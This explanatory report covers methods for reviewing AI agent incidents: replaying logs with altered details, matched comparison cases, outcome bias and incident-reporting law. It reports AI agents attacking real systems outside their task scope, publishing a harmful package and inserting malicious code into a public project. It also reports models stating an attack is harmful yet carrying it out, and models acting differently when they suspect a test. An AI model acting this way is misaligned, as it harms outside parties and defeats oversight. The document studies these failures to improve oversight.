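In a replay, researchers copy the log of an incident up to a chosen point, change one detail, and let the model continue from there. Because a model's output varies between attempts, they repeat this many times and count how often the harmful action follows. They do the same with the log unchanged. If 80% of the unchanged replays end in harm and 30% of the altered ones do, the change has cut the rate at that point by 50 percentage points.

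Replaying an incident removes most of the problems with comparing recorded runs. Both groups of replays have the same model, task and history, so none of these can explain the difference between them. Replays also let researchers test a safeguard that no recorded run had, which would have been useful for AISI's 122 runs.

The number of replays limits how small an effect they can detect. With 25 replays, a true rate of 50% could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

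### What Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed

By September, the incident that most worried Anthropic was one in which Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that deliberately examine new packages. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this, and had concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

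If a mistaken belief was the cause, better evidence should have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this by replaying the log from two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just as it was about to commit to its plan. Researchers added technical details to suggest that the internet was real. At the later point, these details raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. At the earlier point, the rate of acting outside the test environment stayed between 74% and 89%.

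When the researchers instead added a line saying outright that the system was on the public internet and was not a copy, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This partly supports the July reviewers' suggestion that telling the model it was online might have helped. A reviewer still shouldn't expect the model to draw the right conclusion from hints.

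Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system, but during the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so the July explanation was at best incomplete. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's stated beliefs.

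#### Reminding the model of its scope

The researchers also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. They placed it at different distances from a harmful action.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A reviewer who read only the incident would probably recommend stating the scope clearly, and this is evidence that doing so helps. It also suggests that timing matters a lot. Anthropic thinks the model's recent activity builds a kind of momentum that can override an instruction. If so, a developer might do better to repeat the reminder before each risky action than to write a longer one at the start.

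However, the replays don't show how well an instruction at the start would have worked. Mythos 5 was already close to a harmful action when it got the reminder. An instruction in the original prompt would have been much further back in the context by then, but it might have kept the model from choosing the plan. To find out, researchers would have to run the task from the beginning, with and without the instruction.

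Other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The same change can therefore work on one model and have little effect on another.

### A decision to stop that looked like luck

In July, Anthropic's reviewers were right to be cautious about the internal research model that had abandoned its attack when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic resampled that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the other continuations, and the company now says that the stop "may have been a lucky outcome." The previous section classed this case as a recovery, but the replays suggest that chance also played a large part.

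Reviewers usually can't tell from a single run whether a model stops reliably or only sometimes. When a model that stops one time in four happens to stop, it leaves the same log as a model that always stops. Ten replays can separate the two, because the first model would almost never stop in all ten. Reviewers can also replay near-misses, where a company might otherwise credit the model with good judgement and take no further action.

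### AISI's October replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI used the same method in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to study the model's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers made such a summary from the log just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet.

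They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every replay they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly made a large difference. AISI had listed the lack of an explicit instruction among the reasons for the incident, and this result supports that explanation.

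The position of the instructions may explain much of the apparent conflict between AISI's result with the 16 clarifications and Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the model. Anthropic put its sentence in the last thing the model read before acting, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a summary of earlier work, and Mythos 5 responds much better to a recent reminder than to an older one. But the two groups also replayed different incidents, and nobody seems to have varied both position and wording in the same experiment.

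Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the replays to ask the model questions. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it returned to the task. Five of the six other models in their main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the questions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models. Even so, an investigator who interviews a model after an incident shouldn't assume that its answers predict what it will do.

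#### New scenarios and reasons for not attacking

Replays of one incident can't show whether the behaviour is common, so the AISI researchers wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. Each scenario included a cybersecurity challenge and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasoning of models that didn't.

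| | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
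| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 and Sol rank in the same order as in the original 122 runs, where Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs and Sol in 3%. The percentages aren't comparable because the researchers designed the new scenarios to resemble the incident and counted a narrower kind of action. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

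The last column matters when uneventful runs are used as comparison cases. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have equally clean records, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if it had better tools or an easier target. Reviewers can record why nothing happened in an uneventful run, just as they can for a near-miss.

### The limits of replays

#### Simulated surroundings

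Researchers can't let a model repeat a real attack, so another AI model usually invents the replies from websites and other tools. The results will be unreliable if those replies differ from what the real internet would have returned, or if the model being tested notices that they are invented. In 89% of the new AISI scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The main replay results therefore exclude Astra, and its 32% in the table is hard to interpret.

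#### Misbehaviour already in the log

A replay starts partway through an incident, so the model inherits whatever has already happened. Mythos 5 had been preparing its attack for some time when AISI's replays began. The replays therefore measure whether a model will continue an attack, which may be much more likely than starting one. Opus 5, for example, was among the models that frequently continued Mythos 5's attack, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of the new scenarios.

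Anthropic also built a full simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, so its runs don't start from a harmful log. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Since they were right, it's unclear whether they would have done the same to a real company.

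#### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt, and better if it believes someone is testing its conduct. Both can happen in the same run, and researchers can't simply subtract one effect from the other.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of AISI's new scenarios. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked less. They may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they are better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Comparing Mythos 5 with itself under two conditions is safer, provided that the change in the log doesn't also make the model more likely to suspect a test.

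#### Automated graders

Thousands of long transcripts are too many for people to read, so both groups used Claude models to classify what happened in the replays. METR and Redwood relied heavily on Sol to analyse the OpenAI transcripts, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

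Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate, which makes sense if the grader makes the same errors in every condition. Suppose the grader misses one in ten of the replays in which the model stopped. True stopping rates of 90% and 40% would be measured as 81% and 36%, and the conclusion would be the same. But a grader that can see the added reminder might expect the model to stop, and so count unclear cases as stops. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the altered part of the log from the grader and having people check a random sample from each condition.

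#### Access to the model

Replaying an incident requires the exact model version that was running at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted access to it. METR and Redwood couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting a model that has just attacked another company makes sense for security. But as long as nobody can run it, researchers can't use replays to test whether a solvable task or a clearer instruction would have kept its agents out of the attack.

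## Whether people learn more when they review successes too

Comparison cases help only if reviewers draw sound lessons from them. Psychologists have tested whether people improve more when they review their successes as well as their failures, and whether knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgement of it. They mostly studied soldiers, students and online volunteers. None of the studies below involved people reviewing AI incidents, so it's uncertain how well the results apply to that work.

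### A field experiment with soldiers

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite unit of the Israeli army. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone for several hours, trying to reach about five points quickly without looking at a map. Afterwards, a commander reviewed the exercise with him for about 15 minutes. The unit's commanders normally asked only about what had gone wrong.

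In the second week of the course, one company kept the usual reviews, while commanders in the other also asked about the decisions behind the successful parts of the route. Reviews took about the same time in both companies, so extra attention can't explain a difference between them. The scores, available for 76 soldiers, depended almost entirely on how many points a soldier reached and how fast.

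| | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First exercise after the change | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second exercise | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third exercise | 71.3 | 76.4 |
| Gain | 16.9 | 30.0 |

The company that also reviewed its successes gained 13 points more. This result is of borderline statistical significance. Ellis and Davidi report a p-value of 0.05 for the difference in trend, but their test statistic gives a p-value of 0.055. A soldier's company explains only about 5% of the variation in how fast soldiers improved.

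That company also started lower, so it may just have been catching up. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company. But its final lead was only five points, about one standard error if the companies were of similar size, so chance could easily have produced it.

The larger problem is that there were only two companies. Each had its own three commanders, and the companies trained a week apart, so better commanders or better weather could explain the gap. Some soldiers listed fog or a full moon among the reasons for their results. Davidi, who knew the hypothesis, also attended every review. The army didn't allow a group that reviewed only successes, or one that had no reviews.

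Interviews with ten soldiers from each company give clearer evidence of what the new reviews changed. Each soldier chose one success and one failure from the past week and listed the causes of each. Before the change, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, the average for a success was 7.3 in the company that reviewed successes and still 4.0 in the other. When the second company adopted the new method two months later, its average rose to 7.1.

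So people apparently don't look as hard for the causes of a success unless someone asks them to. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, but the difference is another reason to examine uneventful runs as closely as incidents.

### What to look for in a success

*Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2006 laboratory experiment in which people reviewed their correct actions, their mistakes, or both. After a failure, every kind of review helped, and reviewing both helped most. After a success, people improved most when they reviewed only their mistakes, possibly because people feel safer discussing their mistakes when the result was good.

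This suggests that a team reviewing a successful deployment should ask what nearly went wrong rather than what went well. Ellis and colleagues also report that people learned as much from watching a film of someone else's review as from taking part in one. That is mildly encouraging for companies that publish their incident reviews, though a written report may hold attention less well than a film.

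The evidence that reviews help at all is much stronger. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people or teams who held a review did better by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They call the first figure a 25% improvement, but it means that the average participant would move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. These averages measure the benefit of holding a review, but not how much of that benefit comes from including successes.

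### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People tend to think worse of a decision once they know it ended badly, even if they already knew the risks. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In one of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

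Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said it shouldn't, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In another of their experiments, the worse decision came with the better outcome. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing which deck to draw a card from, and that both of them would get $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a loss, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a win. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less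 willing.

The original sample was tiny, but a larger study found the same result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that the outcome shouldn't count, and they showed the bias too, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Neither study included people who weren't told the outcome, so we can't tell whether failure lowers the ratings, success raises them, or both.

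Outcomes affect what people do next as well as how they rate a decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them little information. A company that rewrites its procedures after a single incident could be making the same mistake.

Reviewers can reasonably learn from an outcome when they don't know how risky an action was, because the harm it did is evidence about the risk. Baron and Hershey removed this justification by telling participants the probabilities. Reviewers of AI incidents rarely know the probabilities, so they can reasonably conclude from an incident that something was more dangerous than they thought. But the outcome shouldn't affect their answer to a factual question, such as whether anyone properly checked the agent's command before it ran.

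Deciding whether someone checked a command often requires some judgement. Suppose a reviewer compares 100 incidents with 100 uneventful deployments. In each group, a person clearly checked the command in 40 cases and clearly didn't in another 40. In the other 20, somebody clicked "approve" within a few seconds. If the reviewer counts these quick clicks as checks in the uneventful deployments but not in the incidents, 60 incidents but only 40 uneventful deployments will seem to lack a check. The odds ratio will be (60/40) ÷ (40/60), or 2.25, although the two groups were identical.

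Reviewers should therefore rate each practice before they know how the case ended. A colleague can cut each log off before any harm occurs, remove later comments and mix the incidents with uneventful runs. An experienced reviewer may still guess the outcome from the agent's earlier behaviour. Baron and Hershey suggest a weaker remedy, reconsidering a bad decision from the viewpoint of the person who made it. They didn't test whether this works, and their results give some reason for doubt, since students who thought the outcome was irrelevant still couldn't ignore it.

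### When failure is the better teacher

Other research seems to favour studying failures. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) examined the records of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. These organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly than what they learned from successes.

Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons who carried out about 6,500 operations with a new technology over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

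Both studies are observational, so learning may not explain all of the improvement. After a failed launch, an organisation might retire the rocket or take on easier missions. A surgeon with many recent successes might receive different patients. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences, but some differences probably went unrecorded.

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems, and in those with simple tasks, people have learned more from success than from failure. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, asked people questions with two possible answers, then told them whether they were right. Either response revealed the correct answer, but in five studies with 1,674 people, participants did worse on a later test if they had been told they were wrong.

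The tendency to learn less from failure than from success is real but easy to remove. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) replicated it with 520 people, but it disappeared when they presented the payment as something participants could lose, or when they spelled out the correct answer. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments. In most of them, people learned less from failure, but not when the task followed a rule and participants received a short explanation of the rule after the feedback. In some of those conditions, they learned more from failure than from success.

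*You Think Failure is Hard?*, a review of this research by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, gives two reasons people struggle to learn from failure. Failing hurts, so people avoid paying attention to it. A failure is also harder to interpret than a success, because people can learn from it what to avoid but not directly what to do.

These two reasons can reconcile most of the findings. A colleague's failed operation threatens a surgeon's self-esteem less than their own does, so it's easier to study. An organisation usually holds an inquiry after losing a rocket, but is much less likely to hold one after a successful launch. The inquiry supplies the explanation that people in the simplest experiments never got. Launch organisations may therefore have learned more from failures partly because they investigated them more thoroughly. On the navigation course, commanders did investigate successes,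 and the soldiers may have learned from those successes. I find this account plausible, but the studies differ in so many ways that none really tests it.

The studies also address different questions, and the answer to both can be yes. Madsen and Desai estimated whether organisations learn more from one more failure than from one more success. Ellis and Davidi asked whether people who already review their failures learn more by reviewing successes too.

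If AI developers learn the way the surgeons did, a company may learn more from another company's incident than from its own. That would be a good reason to publish detailed incident reviews and to let people from outside the team take part in them.

### Safety-II

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has made the broadest case for studying success. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he calls the traditional approach "Safety-I". Under this approach, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people learn mainly by investigating accidents. Under "Safety-II", safety means that as many things as possible go right, and researchers study how people achieve this in everyday work. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator studies the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes.

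Hollnagel's argument depends on the claim that people constantly adjust what they do because written procedures never fit every situation. In his account, those adjustments usually make the work succeed and occasionally make it fail. If so, an investigator who finds that somebody departed from the procedure before an accident hasn't found what made that day different, because people may depart from it just as often when the work goes well.

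Everyday work can also include safeguards that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer might always check which database an agent is connected to before starting it. An incident review is unlikely to mention this habit unless the engineer forgot to check.

Nancy Leveson rejected Hollnagel's account in a 2020 paper. She argued that "Safety-I" bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, which is to analyse hazards in advance and design systems to avoid them, rather than just wait for accidents and count failures. She proposed her own systems approach as "Safety-III". Dominic Cooper, a safety psychologist, objected that Safety-II has little empirical evidence behind it.

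Hollnagel had already written, in a 2015 white paper with Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite, that Safety-II and the older approach complement each other and that organisations should combine them. They also advised people who study success to stay alert to possible failure. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that organisations will stop investigating accidents, but it doesn't answer Cooper. Leveson's historical criticism also seems largely right, since hazard analysis is much older than Safety-II. But even if Hollnagel described the older approach unfairly, people who review incidents can still neglect ordinary work.

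### Studying successes and comparing with them

Researchers who study only successes can't tell whether a common habit is associated with safety. Suppose a researcher watches 20 trouble-free deployments and finds that in 18 of them, an engineer read the agent's plan before letting it start. Before recommending this habit, the researcher needs to know how often engineers did the same in similar deployments that ended in incidents. If they read the plan in 18 of 20, the odds ratio for an incident with the habit versus without it is 1, so the habit shows no association with safety. If they read it in only 10 of 20, the odds ratio is about 0.11, which is a good reason to investigate the habit further.

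Open-ended study of successes still helps reviewers decide what to compare. They can only calculate an odds ratio for a practice that somebody recorded, and nobody will record a habit they have never noticed. Watching ordinary work could reveal the habit, and a matched comparison could then test whether it's associated with fewer incidents.

Ellis and Davidi measured whether soldiers got better at their own task, so their experiment leaves open whether comparison cases improve incident reviews. An AI incident reviewer usually has to explain what someone else or a model did, and recommend a change. A more direct test would use incidents where replays have already shown which change prevents the harm. Researchers could randomly give some reviewers only the incident logs and others the same logs with matched uneventful runs, then count how many in each group recommend that change.

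## Carrying out a matched review of AI incidents

A hypothetical cloud company hosts coding agents for 6,000 software teams. Over a year, 40 of the teams lose data they needed because an agent deleted it. The company wants to know whether to require human approval before every irreversible deletion. A real company with good logs could carry out the same review.

### Stating the question

The reviewer first defines the practice precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether a team had it. In this review, a team has the practice if its system holds each irreversible deletion until a person approves that specific command; "human oversight" would be too vague a definition.

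Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a scale that could help with a matched review. It scores whether a person decides, a person approves or the system decides. It also scores how easily people can override the system and how quickly they notice a failure. The overall score is the worst of the three, but a reviewer should record each score separately. Otherwise a team that requires approval but notices failures slowly could get the same score as a team that doesn't require approval.

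The reviewer then defines an incident as an event in which an agent destroys data that the owner wanted to keep and that nobody can restore within an hour. This definition has to include deletions that someone approved by mistake. If it covered only unapproved deletions, every incident would lack approval by definition, and the reviewer could not tell whether approval helps.

The reviewer next defines the source population. The company hears about lost data when a team asks for help, so the reviewer excludes teams that run their own backups and would never have asked. The reviewer also excludes agents without permission to delete live data, leaving about 4,000 deployments.

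The reviewer should write all this down before reading any logs, because anyone who tests enough practices will find some that look significant by chance.

### What to match on

In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) recommend finding similar deployments by matching on intended use. They argue that matching on vendor or model is unreliable because people use a popular model for many unrelated jobs, and two systems built on different models can carry much the same risk.

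Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the database, has automated this matching. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, worded as it might have been before deployment. It does the same for each system in a company's inventory, and software then finds the statements closest in meaning. A company with a coding assistant in its inventory can therefore find an incident in which a tool built on a different model suggested unlicensed code.

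Trustible uses the method to warn companies about past incidents, but a reviewer could use it to find comparison cases. The statements are convenient for this because they don't show which deployment failed. A person should check the matches, since the language model may get a system's purpose wrong, and Kornilova and colleagues give no figures on how often the matches are right.

To estimate the effect of a practice, the reviewer of the deletions would match on four features besides intended use, because two agents that both tidy up old files may differ greatly in how much damage they can do.

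| Feature | How to record it | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | A statement of purpose that doesn't mention the outcome | Different jobs carry different risks |
| Permissions | What the agent could delete when the task began | Teams may require approval mainly for agents with broad access |
| Task difficulty | How often other agents complete similar tasks | An agent that can't finish a task may try riskier commands |
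| Model version | The exact version, not the product name | Versions with similar names can behave very differently |
| Date | The day of the incident | Models and practices both change over time |

Model version alone is a poor basis for matching, but it can matter a great deal, as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios showed.

The reviewer shouldn't judge difficulty by how long the agent worked, because waiting for approval itself makes a run longer.

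Matching on every feature at once soon becomes impossible. Five features with four categories each give 1,024 combinations, which leaves about four deployments per combination in this population, so many incidents would have too few matches. Matching on broad categories and adjusting for finer differences in the analysis works better.

### Sampling and coding

For each incident, the reviewer lists the matching deployments that were running that day and draws four at random, which gives 160 comparison cases. A colleague removes everything that would reveal the outcome, and two people independently code all 200 cases.

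*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful way to review errors and near-misses involving clinical AI, adapted from the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Staff record the tool, the user's role, the input, the output and what a safe output would have been, and investigators add details such as the model version and logs. In a trial with five illustrative cases, two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. This is a weak test, because both reviewers apparently helped write the paper and real records are messier. The process also has no comparison cases, but a hospital could add them by recording the same details for uneventful uses.

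Coders must record each practice as it stood just before the incident, because teams often add a safeguard straight after losing data. Suppose 24 of the 40 teams had no approval step at the time of the incident, and 12 of these added one within a week. A coder who checks the settings a month later will find that only 12 of the 40 (30%) lack approval. If 35% of the comparison cases lack it, approval will seem to make deletions more likely. Coders need a dated history of each team's settings, and should write "unknown" where none exists.

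### The result

| | Comparison cases without approval | Comparison cases with approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the 24 incidents without approval | 36 | 60 |
| Matched to the 16 incidents with approval | 20 | 44 |

When every incident has the same number of comparison cases, the reviewer can calculate a matched odds ratio by hand with the Mantel-Haenszel method. The calculation uses only comparison cases that differ from their matched incident in whether the team had approval. In 60 of these, the comparison team had approval and the team with the incident didn't. The reverse was true in 20. The odds ratio for lacking approval is therefore 60/20, or 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.4.

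If the association is causal, the reviewer can also estimate how many incidents approval would have prevented. Of the 40 incidents, 60% lacked approval, and an odds ratio of 3 implies that approval would have prevented two thirds of those. The preventable share of all incidents is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.4, or 16 incidents a year. The ends of the interval give estimates of about 7 and 20. Managers will probably find this more useful than an odds ratio, because they can weigh it against the hours people would spend approving commands.

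The report should give these figures along with the definitions, the number of cases the coders couldn't classify, and how often the two coders disagreed.

### How many incidents a review needs

Let *p*₀ be the share of comparison cases that lack the practice, *p*₁ the share expected among incidents, *m* the number of comparison cases per incident, and *p* the share in the whole sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level:

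incidents needed ≈ (1 + 1/*m*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × 7.85 / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

If 30% of comparison cases lack the practice, an odds ratio of 3 means that about 56% of incidents lack it.

| Comparison cases lacking the practice | Odds ratio to detect | Incidents needed, one comparison case each | Incidents needed, four each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3 | 56 | 33 |
| 30% | 2 | 142 | 84 |
| 5% | 3 | 178 | 83 |
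| 95% | 3 | 476 | 380 |

Using four comparison cases per incident instead of one greatly reduces the number of incidents a review needs, but adding a fifth would lower the number in the first row only from 33 to 31. The last row describes a new safeguard that few teams have adopted. Reviewers will seldom have enough incidents to judge such a safeguard, however many comparison cases they collect.

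The formula ignores matching, which can sharply increase the number of incidents needed if partners tend to have the same practices. To detect an odds ratio of 3 with one partner per incident, a reviewer needs about 29 pairs in which only one deployment has the practice. In the earlier example of partners from the same company, only one pair in 20 differed in this way, so the reviewer would need about 580 incidents.

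#### Incidents that belong together

It is often unclear how many incidents there are. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that the European Commission's draft reporting guidance assumes each incident involves a single agent failing on a single occasion.

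The value of each case in a matched review depends on how much new information it adds. If incidents come in groups of size *k*, a rough estimate of the number of independent incidents is the total divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how similar the cases within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Forty deletions in ten groups of four, with *r* at 0.5, count as about 16 independent incidents. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would count as about one if *r* were 0.9. A reviewer can keep one run from each campaign or treat the whole campaign as a single case. Runs of one model on similar tasks need the same care.

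#### Five incidents, or one

With five incidents, only an extreme pattern is informative. If 35% of comparison cases lack approval, all five incidents would lack it by chance about 0.5% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of an association. At least four of the five would lack it by chance about 5% of the time, which is much weaker evidence. The reviewer should draw many comparison cases, perhaps 20 per incident, to estimate the 35% figure precisely, and should describe the five incidents individually.

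A reviewer with only one incident cannot calculate an association, but can reconstruct what happened, compare the incident with a few closely matched uneventful runs, and replay it with the suspected cause changed.

A calculation adds little when there is only one case to study. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that kill switches and human approval would have cut the expected loss by 83%, but this figure rests on their assumption that a failure would have had a 15% chance of causing harm with those controls in place. Nobody can learn that probability from one accident. It is more useful to record the case in a standard form, so that someone can later pool it with others.

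### Two checks on the result

#### Unreported incidents

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing data without assuming that they resemble the observed data. The analyst calculates the answer under the most extreme values the missing data could take, then reports the lowest and highest results as bounds. Srivastava and Sah suggest using these bounds with incident databases.

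Without the matching, the deletion review gives an odds ratio of 2.8. Suppose up to ten more teams lost data and told nobody. The odds ratio would rise to 3.9 if all ten lacked approval and fall to 1.7 if all ten had it, so approval would be associated with fewer incidents in either case. Bringing the odds ratio down to 1 would take about 29 hidden incidents, all in teams with approval.

The lower bound is plausible, because an employee who approved a disastrous command has a good reason to keep quiet. The range doesn't account for chance, and it depends on the limit of ten hidden incidents. Without a limit, almost any odds ratio would be possible, so the reviewer should base the limit on evidence, such as a random check of the logs.

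#### Unmeasured confounders

Teams in a hurry may skip approval and also give their agents careless instructions. If nobody recorded which teams were in a hurry, the analyst can't adjust for hurry, but can work out how strong its effects would have to be to fully explain the link between skipped approval and incidents. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a measure of this, the *E-value*, in 2017.

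Suppose hurry is *a* times as common among teams without approval, and multiplies the risk of an incident by *b*. The most it can inflate the risk ratio is *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* equal to *b* and solving for the value that would explain away the whole risk ratio *R* gives:

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To fully explain the association, a confounder would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among teams without the practice and multiply the risk by at least 3.4. If one of these factors were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

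In the deletion review, incidents are rare enough to treat the odds ratio of 3 as a risk ratio, so the E-value is 5.4. If hurry were three times as common without approval and tripled the risk, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.8, which isn't enough to explain a ratio of 3. But the E-value for the lower end of the interval, 1.4, is only 2.1. Hurry could easily have effects that large, so the reviewer can't rule out that chance and hurry together produced the result.

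An E-value covers only confounding. It can be high in a study with badly chosen comparison cases or coders who knew the outcomes.

### What companies have to report

The imaginary company has a list of every deployment, dated records of its settings, and logs of runs without incidents. Outside reviewers seldom have any of these, and the new reporting laws do little to make them available.

| | What companies must report | Near-misses | False alarms or denominators |
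| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Companies must consider them, but needn't report each one | No |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | One narrow kind | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | One narrow kind | No |

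Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report these incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but companies probably have little to report under it yet, because in July the EU postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

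Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report incidents, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign it must report an incident within two to 15 days, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. A regulator could not learn from these reports how many similar runs went well.

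The AI Act doesn't mention near-misses, but the code mentions them three times, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Signatories must consider near-misses when they identify risks, and a sufficiently worrying one can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They also accept that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before they notice the incident, so they need to keep records beforehand. If they also keep records of ordinary runs, they will have comparison cases.

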